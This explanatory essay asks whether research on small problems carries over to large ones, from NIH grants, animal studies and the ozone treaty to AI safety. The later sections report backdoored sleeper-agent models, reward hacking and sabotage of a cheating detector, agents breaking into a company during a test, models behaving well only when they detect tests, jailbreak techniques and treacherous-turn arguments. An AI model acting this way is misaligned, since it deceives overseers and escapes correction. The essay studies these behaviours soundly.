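Li, Azoulay and Sampat also compared grants whose summaries mentioned a disease, about half the total, with the rest. Patents cited work from 35% of the first group and 30% of the second. Someone who traced those patents back to their sources would find that about 46% of the grants behind them had mentioned no disease. This sounds like a triumph for research without a practical aim, much like the 41% in Comroe and Dripps's study, but in fact such grants did slightly worse. (For patents on marketed drugs, the two groups did about equally well, though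 the grants that mentioned no disease may have taken longer.)

### Luck at the cut-off

A citation doesn't prove that an invention depended on the grant. A company might have made it anyway, and the NIH may fund areas where inventions are already likely. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) dealt with this problem by looking for research areas that had received extra funding by chance.

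Reviewers score applications for NIH grants, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are hardly better than those just below it. If a research area has ten applications close to the cut-off, about five would be funded on average. If seven are funded, the area has received a windfall that has little to do with how promising it is. If areas with windfalls later have more patents, the money is probably the cause.

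By this method, an extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included related patents that didn't cite NIH work, so it allowed for public money replacing private money. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from about zero to just over five. A second method, which compared areas over time without relying on luck, gave 3.6 patents and a narrower range.

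The same $10 million led to only about 0.054 patents on approved drugs. An approved drug has about eight patents on average, so if each patent contributes equally, the NIH spends roughly $1.5 billion for each additional drug. That can still be a good investment, since Azoulay and colleagues estimate very roughly that a dollar of funding produces $2.34 in drug sales.

They also looked at which disease areas benefited. Most NIH institutes are responsible for a disease or a part of the body, such as cancer or the heart, but the research they fund can also help with others. For example, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps researchers who work on ageing. An extra $10 million produced 1.4 patents connected with the same disease area and 2.2 connected with others. (These are separate estimates, so they don't add up to 2.7.)

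Azoulay and colleagues conclude that more than half the benefit goes to other diseases. "About half" is safer, because the method that didn't rely on luck gave 2.7 patents for the same area and 2.3 for others. They also assigned each patent to the disease area of the institute that had funded most of the research it cited, but a patent can cite mainly cancer research without being for a cancer drug.

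Even so, spillover on this scale gives a government that cares about all diseases a strong reason to support narrow research. The reason is weaker for a researcher who wants to cure one particular disease, because about half of what her work produces will probably help with something else, and she can't predict what.

Detailed controls for differences between research areas hardly changed the estimates. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH may be unable to tell in advance which areas have the most potential. Reviewers may still be able to pick good projects within an area. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported that, among more than 130,000 funded grants, those with better reviewer scores produced more citations and patents.

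### From animals to patients

The NIH studies count anything useful that came out of a grant, but researchers who test a treatment on animals usually hope for a specific result, that the same treatment will work in people. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (2024), Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues collected 122 systematic reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases and checked how far each therapy had got. The table gives their results for therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old.

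| Field | Therapies | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Gained approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

The overall 5% depends heavily on the mix of diseases. More than half the therapies were for the heart and circulation, and almost none of those gained approval, compared with about one in ten of the others. The numbers in the smaller fields are too low for firm comparisons. The 20% for cancer, for example, represents three therapies.

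Ineichen and colleagues' 5% is the share of therapies tested in animals, whatever the result, that were later approved. It is unrelated to the 5% of NIH grants behind marketed drugs. People sometimes misread it. *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review that favours methods without animals, treats it as the share of therapies approved after succeeding in animals. But Sueur rightly points out that a therapy can miss approval because of a lack of money, manufacturing trouble or a badly designed trial, so some of these failures don't count against the animal studies.

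The true rate may well be lower. Ineichen and colleagues found their therapies through reviews of how treatments move from animals to people, and scientists may be more likely to write such reviews when a treatment in their field has already reached patients. For 49 of the therapies, the first animal study they could find came out after the first human trial, so the animal work can't have led to the trial.

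Ineichen and colleagues also report a much more encouraging figure, an 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. This is an average of ratios, each comparing the share of human studies of a therapy that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive. It is not the chance that a positive animal result will hold in people. If the human share was half the animal share for one drug and double it for another, the average could be a perfect 1, even though the animal results were a poor guide to the human results for both drugs.

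The share of studies with positive results fell as the tests got stricter, from 79% in animal studies to 62% in human studies of all kinds and 50% in randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many animal studies and early human trials were unreliable because they lacked proper randomisation or blinding.

Some animal studies also left out what makes the human problem hard. In studies of cardiac arrest, researchers gave animals the drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while patients received it after about 19 minutes. Researchers have often tested stroke drugs on young, healthy animals, though most stroke patients are old and many have other illnesses.

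Other counts that start from animal work are similarly discouraging. *Animal to human translation*, a review of such counts, describes one in which only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* covers 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injury in small rodents, 20% of which were followed up in human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose later history the reviewers could classify, three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in the animals. Another 29 had approval for some other use, but not necessarily because of the rodent studies. These include statins, which doctors were already prescribing for cholesterol.

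### One set of mouse data, three conclusions

By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every one had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Seok, Warren and colleagues investigated whether the use of mouse models was part of the reason.

Researchers measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four volunteers given a small dose of a bacterial toxin. They compared the results with those from mice that members of the same research programme had injured, burned or poisoned in similar ways. They looked at 4,918 genes that have a counterpart in mice and whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people.

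In the injured patients and the burned patients, 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice the figure was 47% to 63%, and chance alone would give 50%. The size of a gene's change in mice explained at most 9% of the variation in people. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice but took one to six months or more in the patients.

Seok and colleagues acknowledged some limits. The patients' burns covered a median of 53% of the body and the mice's only 25%, because mice rarely survive larger ones without intensive care. Mice also tolerate inflammation far better than people do. The dose of toxin that kills most mice is hundreds of thousands of times the dose that can put a person into shock.

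Two years later, *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2015) analysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. It considered only genes that changed significantly in both species, and found that 77% to 93% of them changed in the same direction.

Both results can be correct. Suppose that 1,000 genes respond to injury in people, that only 200 of them respond in mice, and that 180 of those change in the same direction as in people. The other 800 fluctuate randomly in mice, so about 400 will seem to match by chance. Agreement is then 58% across all 1,000 genes and 90% across the 200 that respond in mice.

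The higher figure is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a mouse study. Takao and Miyakawa had to know which genes change in people before they could choose their genes. A researcher with only mouse data doesn't know this and is often trying to find it out. Their result does show that when a gene responds in both species, it usually changes in the same direction.

To avoid choosing among genes, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, used all the measured genes and grouped them into pathways, sets of genes that work together. They then compared 8 human and 9 mouse studies in pairs. The active pathways overlapped more than chance would explain in 57% of human-mouse pairs, 96% of human-human pairs and only 47% of mouse-mouse pairs.

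The mouse models varied widely around this average. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and mice with a punctured bowel both closely resembled most groups of patients. Mice given bacterial toxin through a stomach tube didn't resemble the patients at all. So researchers need some human data to work out which mouse model suits which disease. Even a good match in gene activity doesn't guarantee that a drug will work.

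### An ozone treaty that slowed global warming

There are too few large global risks to calculate a success rate like those for grants and drugs. But scientists have measured one case unusually well, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. This narrow treaty at first covered eight chemicals: five CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade, and later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban.

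CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12, one of the most common, warms the planet about as much as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out this effect in 1975, but the negotiators mainly wanted to save the ozone layer.

The benefit to the climate was nevertheless very large. The official 2010 scientific assessment estimated that the treaty was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about five times the yearly target of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. The 2022 assessment estimated that the treaty would avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of this century. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it would avoid about 2.5°C by 2100, partly because without it, more ultraviolet light would have harmed plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon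 dioxide.

These estimates compare the real world with one in which CFC use kept growing by about 3% a year. That growth is plausible over a few decades but much less so over a century, because governments would probably have acted at some point without this treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The 2.5°C is therefore best read as the extra warming we would have had if governments had never acted to limit CFCs.

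The treaty also created a new problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the planet. A tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, causes well over 1,000 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is still much less than a tonne of CFC-12 causes, but demand for cooling was growing fast. Scientists expected that, without new limits, HFCs would add 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

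In 2016 governments therefore adopted the Kigali Amendment, under which most countries will cut their use of HFCs by 80% or more by the late 2040s. If they comply, HFCs should add less than 0.1°C of warming. HFCs are harmless to ozone, so the amendment had little to do with the Montreal Protocol's original purpose. But the treaty already had expert panels, trade rules and a fund for poorer countries, and governments could use all of these to address part of the climate problem.

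Governments have had much less success limiting carbon dioxide than CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol followed the Montreal Protocol in setting binding targets for rich countries first, but world emissions kept rising. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy.

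## Does work on today's AI systems reduce the risks from far more capable ones?

After a treatment works in mice, a drug company can test it on people. AI safety researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most, which would be far more capable than people at almost everything, because nobody has built one. They therefore study weaker systems and have to judge how much of what they learn will apply to the more capable ones. Much of this work concerns alignment, the field that Wentworth and Greenblatt disagreed about.

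### Hidden triggers and treacherous turns

Some failures in today's AI systems may be microcosms, tractable problems that share the important features of larger future ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model by tampering with its training data or parameters. The model works normally until it receives a secret trigger, and then it reliably misbehaves. The paper compares this to a "treacherous turn", in which a future system behaves well while people can correct it and stops behaving well when they no longer can. Ordinary testing may miss the danger in both cases.

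Researchers can experiment on trojans but not on treacherous turns. In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues looked for trojans in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. For each label, they searched for the smallest patch that would make the program give that label to any picture. Usually the patch has to be fairly large, so an unusually small one suggests a trojan. The patches they found didn't look like the original triggers, but the researchers could still use them to train the hidden behaviour away.

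Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that research on planted trojans could be irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced systems turns out to be very different. They see "at least some chance" that the research will carry over, partly because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has proved durable.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it looked safer than it was. A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that they could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave by applying a simple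 statistical test to its internal activity. They warned that this might be easy only because people had deliberately trained the models to misbehave.

The failure of safety training is probably more informative than the success of the statistical test. If a remedy can't remove a trojan that the testers designed themselves, it is hard to trust it against one that nobody knows about. (A planted habit may also be more stubborn than one that arises by accident, so even this inference isn't certain.)

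Hendrycks and Mazeika also give reasons for early work that don't depend on any one microcosm. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and users still face the resulting security problems. Early research can also make safety features cheaper, so that future developers include more of them, and it gives governments tested methods to adopt in a crisis.

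### Models that know more than their supervisors

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed working on a small version of a different problem, which is how people can supervise a system with more knowledge than they have. The language model GPT-3 had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum. But it tended to continue whatever kind of text it received, and would imitate a badly informed stranger as readily as a doctor. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they had the potential to do better than at least some people at a particular task. She thought researchers should practise getting them to perform as well as they could.

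She was less interested in programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so developers have an exact measure to train on, but nobody has one for good health advice.

Her basic experiment "sandwiches" a model between two groups of people. Suppose the model knows more medicine than lay people but less than doctors. The lay people train it, using whatever aids researchers devise, such as a second model that points out errors. The researchers then compare the result with the judgement of doctors who took no part in the training. If lay people can match the doctors this way, similar aids might let the best doctors supervise a model that knows more than they do.

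One reader replied that people have had this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a lawyer to draw up a contract, but the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. The reader expected that an owner trained in law would end up with a much better contract. He also feared that projects judged by human feedback would produce answers that look good to the supervisors without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but thought that attempting sandwiching might lead researchers to methods that go beyond feedback.

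Later experiments partly support Cotra. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two copies of a language model that had the story argued for opposing answers. The people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. But that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped mainly when the judge lacked information. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results were mixed. This second situation is closer to the one that worries Cotra, because future supervisors may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

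Cotra was very uncertain whether her proposal would help with treacherous turns. She expected smaller versions to appear first, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and hoped researchers with practical experience would recognise and study them.

### Capabilities that outrun alignment

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that success with present systems may reveal very little about far more capable ones. He expects some future system's abilities to suddenly extend far beyond anything in its training, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". But he expects that its alignment will not extend with them.

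His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, and it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans learned to reason abstractly, they became able to do things selection had never tested, such as building moon rockets. They could also have made spreading their genes a deliberate goal, but they kept the old desires and invented contraception.

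The analogy rests on an argument about why abilities and goals differ. People learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many tasks, because false beliefs tend to cause trouble whatever someone is trying to do. Building a bridge and destroying it both require understanding how it carries weight. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended. Most goals also give a system a reason to avoid being switched off, so a more capable system may find ways around training meant to make it accept shutdown.

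Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let the operators remove them from a game and answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then their abilities jump, and they stop behaving as they were trained to. On this view, rising scores on alignment tests before the jump do harm because they create false confidence. Soares thinks the underlying problem is a normal scientific problem, not an impossible one, and that almost nobody is working on it. Wentworth similarly complains that most people work around the bottleneck.

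In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to the analogy with human evolution. Natural selection could shape the genes that build a learning brain but could not act directly on what a person learned, so each generation had to start learning again. In Pope's account, human abilities took off when people began to pass on large amounts of knowledge through culture. AI developers train a system's behaviour directly, and language models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so he saw no reason to expect the same cause to produce a similar jump in AI.

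Pope's objection seriously weakens the analogy, but not the argument about goals. Developers can correct a system's goals only while they can recognise bad behaviour, and the problem Cotra describes is that they may lose that ability.

It is also hard to say what would refute Soares's view. He writes that good scores on moral questions are not much evidence either way, and that most of the early evidence he expects has already arrived. He could be persuaded by better theories of intelligence, or by a system that passed certain levels of ability without a left turn, but he doesn't say which levels and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Without a threshold, nobody can tell how much the more capable systems built since 2022 should count for or against his view.

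There is good evidence for a milder claim, that a very capable system can still be unreliable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that even where a program classifies more accurately than people, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games, although the attacking program would lose to ordinary amateurs. Researchers later tried three defences. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained ones. The Go results show that a program can be extremely capable in normal play and still have weaknesses that its developers can't patch one by one. None of these failures confirms a left turn, because they involve mistakes rather than harmful goals.

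### Problems that leaders can see

Even a fix that works perfectly on far more capable systems might do harm if it leads a company to release one sooner. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, which leaders won't wait for.

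Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. His list of hidden problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the danger that advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if they are to help with safety research.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a visible problem will take six years to solve, or three with extra help, and researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving a hidden one. The release is safe only if they have solved both.

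- If leaders always wait for the visible problem, the chance of a safe release is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, without the extra help. With it, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the help does harm.
- If leaders would release the system after three years regardless, the chance of a safe release is zero without the extra help and 27% with it.

If nobody knows which kind of leader is in charge, the extra help does harm when the chance that leaders would wait is above about 57% (27/47).

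Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that unsolved alignment problems were already visible. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another thought that competition would push leaders to release a system even if researchers had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. The contract is weak evidence that leaders won't wait, since an offensive chatbot is a much smaller danger than the ones Dai has in mind, and leaders' willingness to wait may change as systems become more powerful.

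Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, gives a different reply. In Dai's paraphrase, Christiano holds that researchers may have to solve a visible problem before they can solve a hidden one, so they need to align present models before they can learn to align much stronger ones. Suppose that, in the example, the extra work on the visible problem also doubles the yearly chance of solving the hidden one, to 20%. The chance of a safe release is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, slightly better than 47% even if leaders always wait. Dai would still ask whether researchers could choose a less visible problem that is safer to work on.

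Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the same reasoning would justify making AI more capable, since a capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. The reader was more worried that work on visible problems makes hidden ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. Such training can plausibly make hidden problems worse by rewarding mistakes that the raters don't notice.

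In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to the danger of false confidence by saying that many companies had no credible safety work at all, but that researchers should be on guard in future. This reply is weaker now that the leading developers have safety teams. Their advice to measure a model's capabilities as well as its safety has held up better. They noted that a model's score on a safety test often rises simply because the model has become more capable. Training on users' ratings, for example, partly makes models more intelligent, because users prefer intelligent answers. A fix that improves safety without adding to a model's abilities gives a company less reason to hurry, though Dai's argument would still apply if the company's leaders had been waiting for that fix.

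### Ten years of tiny changes to images

One small problem has been studied long enough to test these arguments. In 2013 researchers reported that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label. The attack was simple and the results were easy to score, so it looked like an ideal small problem.

A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels can be represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the photo a cat if the total is positive. Researchers commonly let an attacker change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker shifts every number by the full 8/255 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. A photo that scored 0.9 would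 no longer be labelled a cat, although it would look the same to a person. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers still don't fully understand why these networks are so easy to fool.

The best-known defence, adversarial training, has two steps. For each training picture, the computer first searches for the permitted change that does the most damage. It then adjusts the network to label the altered picture correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for weights *w* that minimise the average of

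max *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*, *y*), where no part of *δ* is larger than 8/255.

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change and *L* measures the network's error.

On a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, strong attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used adversarial training to keep it at about 45%, and by 2024 the best networks had reached about 75%. That is progress, but an attacker can still fool such a network on about one photo in four. In *Position*, a paper on the security of machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider the problem largely unsolved after a decade. They blame part of the slow progress on researchers who often failed to attack their own defences hard enough when testing them.

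Solving the problem completely would not have made classifiers secure, because a real attacker doesn't need to keep changes invisible. Researchers limited the changes to tiny ones because a secure classifier would at least have to withstand those, and because the limit let them compare defences on equal terms.

Much of this work didn't carry over to language models. People attack these models with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Rando and colleagues explain why jailbreaks are a harder problem.

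- Text consists of separate words, and an attacker can't change a word by 3%. Automated searches for the most damaging prompt therefore work badly, and people still find better attacks by hand, through role play or long conversations.
- No natural limit on the attack exists. Any prompt might work, and someone who has a copy of the model can also retrain it.
- Nobody has a formal definition of harmful content. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but judges make mistakes, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack.
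- Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers can't always repeat a test.

Hendrycks and Mazeika foresaw part of this. They wrote that the measure of distance between images might turn out to be irrelevant, but that adversarial training was a general method and could eventually protect other kinds of system. Developers now train language models to resist attacks. The first step of the method is to search for the worst case, but this search works so poorly on text that developers mostly use known attacks instead, which makes the defence much weaker.

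One lesson that did carry over is that a new defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Researchers thought they could detect altered images from a network's internal activity until attackers adapted to evade the detectors. Rando and colleagues report that similar methods for detecting harmful behaviour in language models have also failed under attack.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think this is mainly progress in the average case. Suppose a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the defence stops 99.99%, that chance falls to about 10%. This is a large improvement, but it is much less reassuring when one success could help somebody build a weapon than when the harm is an insult.

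Some of the progress has come from filters outside the models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers placed separate filters around a language model, and in automated tests the share of successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public challenge still got past the filters. Rando and colleagues worry that outsiders can't properly test such layered and partly secret defences.

They also argue that if researchers can't solve carefully defined problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that runs a chatbot can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, whereas the image problem allows no defence except a better classifier. The argument is stronger for the danger Hendrycks and Mazeika had in mind, in which one AI system judges whether another's actions fit human values while the second searches for actions that score well.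 That search could run automatically and without pause, like an attack on an image classifier, so the slow progress on images is a bad sign for anyone hoping to rely on such a judge.

### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking means that an AI system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported what happened when a model learned to reward hack in coding tasks. They first taught it about several ways to cheat, in some cases by training it on invented documents that described them. One way was to make a program quit before the tests ran, while sending the signal that normally means success. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such tricks.

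The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, in tests unrelated to passing coding exercises. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers had it work on code from their own study, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

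The obvious remedy was the usual safety training, which uses people's preferences to shape a model's answers in ordinary conversations. After this training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes many steps on its own. A developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved. This is close to what Dai fears, because the training removed the visible part of the problem and left the rest.

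Three other remedies worked more widely: preventing the model from cheating, giving it safety training in more varied situations, and "inoculation prompting", which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This last remedy changed only one line of the instructions, yet it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. It probably worked because, in the text models learn from, people who cheat also tend to do other bad things. When the instructions allow cheating, it is no longer linked to bad conduct.

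Inoculation prompting is a partial fix, since the model still doesn't do the task. But it stopped most of the damage from spreading, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training its own models. The study doesn't fully support either side of the argument about Soares. A narrow fault spread to behaviour nobody had trained, which supports his view that training can have unexpected effects far from the original task. But inoculation prompting, which is also a narrow change, prevented most of that spread, which suggests that good behaviour can sometimes generalise too.

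The set-up was partly artificial, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. But similar behaviour does occur elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

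AI systems can now also look for remedies. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described automated researchers that mitigated ten target failures. How such fixes perform on failures nobody targeted matters most for the risks from later systems. Researchers can measure this by keeping some kinds of failure out of the search and testing the fix on them afterwards, much as agentic tasks exposed the weakness of training on conversations.

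Even a perfect result on such a test would leave a good deal of doubt. Suppose researchers pick ten kinds of failure at random, hold them back, and find that a fix works on all ten. A fix that fails on a quarter of all kinds would still get this result about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Researchers can also pick only from the kinds of failure that exist today.

### What a weaker system cannot reveal

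Tests of current AI systems can't reveal failures that require abilities no current system has. For example, observing a system that can't escape its developers' control can't establish how a system that can escape would behave. Good behaviour in the weaker system is still some evidence, but how much depends on how likely a harmful goal would be to show in its behaviour.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a training method leaves a system with harmful goals. If tests would reveal such goals half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 18%. If they would reveal them only one time in twenty, a clean result lowers it to about 29%, so the developers learn almost nothing. Cotra's hope for small, early versions of treachery depends on weaker systems revealing harmful goals fairly often. That becomes less likely as systems get better at recognising tests, and in 2025 Joe Needham and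 colleagues found that leading language models could already tell tests from real use much better than chance.

Comparing small and large models helps a little. Hubinger and colleagues found that habits they had planted in models lasted longer in larger ones, which is a reason to worry about still larger models. But we can't tell from a trend across present models what will happen if developers change methods, and the trend may not continue even if they don't.

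Work on today's systems is much more useful if AI abilities grow gradually. Suppose 90% of the fixes that work on one generation of systems also work on the next. After five generations, only 59% of the original fixes would still work, but researchers could find and repair the broken ones at each step, while the systems were only slightly more capable than those they already understood. If Soares is right, most of the change will come in a single step, and developers will discover which fixes have failed only when the system is too capable for them to correct.

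## How should a researcher choose which small problems to work on?

Nobody can know beforehand which small problems will be useful, so a researcher has to rely on rough tests of promise. If 50 of 1,000 candidate problems would help with a large one, a test that passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest would select 40 useful problems and 95 useless ones. This raises the share of useful problems from 5% to about 30%.

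Most of that gain comes from rejecting useless problems, because there are so many of them. A test that passed every useful problem but still passed 10% of the rest would raise the share only to 34%. Adding a second test as good as the original would raise it to 77% if the two tests' errors were independent. Often they won't be, since a researcher who is fond of a problem may judge it too kindly on both.

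The test also rejects ten useful problems. This hardly matters to one researcher, who can work on only a few problems anyway. It matters more if a whole field uses the same test, because then nobody works on those ten.

*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) treats deciding which ideas to pursue as separate from producing ideas and from accepting them as established. It quotes the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who thought that checking a hypothesis takes so much time, energy and money that economy should override every other consideration. Scientists have criteria for deciding what to pursue, such as whether an idea is plausible and whether it would unify or explain things, but they often leave them unstated. Stating these criteria as questions makes it easier to see where each one fails.

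### Who would use the solution, and how?

A researcher can check whether a small problem is worth working on by naming a person or team and writing down what that person or team would do differently if it were solved. "The health ministry would buy this blood test instead of that one" is a good answer, while "we would understand malaria better" is too vague. According to *How To Choose A Subproblem*, the problem an adviser gives a junior researcher is usually already a subproblem of a subproblem, so it helps to keep a record of how it connects to the large problem.

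The same essay warns against insisting that a small problem have a definite use. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, but a graph can show whether a quantity rises, levels off, jumps or repeats. A surprise in the graph may well change the direction of the research, even though nobody can prepare a response to every possible surprise in advance.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, recommends that researchers choose problems on the way to a stated goal. In the discussion of the post, one reader raised a more serious objection, that this kind of reasoning steers people away from the most important breakthroughs. The reader imagined Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Another reader thought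 the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

Mechanics and evolution were hardly small problems, so they are little help in choosing one. CRISPR is a better example for the objector, because the repeats in bacterial DNA were a small problem and in 1987 nobody could have said who would use an explanation of them.

### Does it survive a change of route?

Wentworth's robust solutions pass this test. To apply it, a researcher can list the approaches to the large problem that are still open and mark those that would need a solution to her small problem. If she can mark only one, the usefulness of her work depends on that approach succeeding.

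Such a bet can be reasonable. *How To Choose A Subproblem* admits that the Alignment Research Center's approach could fail at several points, and that much of the work would then lose its value. The test can also mislead by favouring safe but minor tasks, such as buying the snacks in Wentworth's story.

### Does the small version keep the difficulty?

One check is to ask whether a method known to be inadequate for the large problem would solve the small one. If it would, the small problem probably leaves out what makes the large one hard.

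Physicists often simplify a system by taking some quantity to an extreme. *How To Choose A Subproblem* recommends this, but also repeats a quip attributed to the physicist Victor Weisskopf. If theorists had to derive the world from quantum mechanics alone, they would predict gases by assuming a very low density and solids by assuming a very high one, but they would not predict liquids.

Proxy tasks can also leave out what makes the larger problem hard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to ask whether success at the task would make them believe they had come closer to their goal. If it wouldn't, they need another task. The DeepMind team reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a neural network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person.

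For much of 2024 the team measured how few features it could use and how accurately they reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but perfect accuracy seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error would mean or how small it had to be. The team learned far more by using the features to build a classifier. It had predicted that the classifier would handle unfamiliar data better, and this was mostly false.

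Even a sensible proxy can stop measuring what it was chosen to measure. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers altered its internal activity to weaken this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

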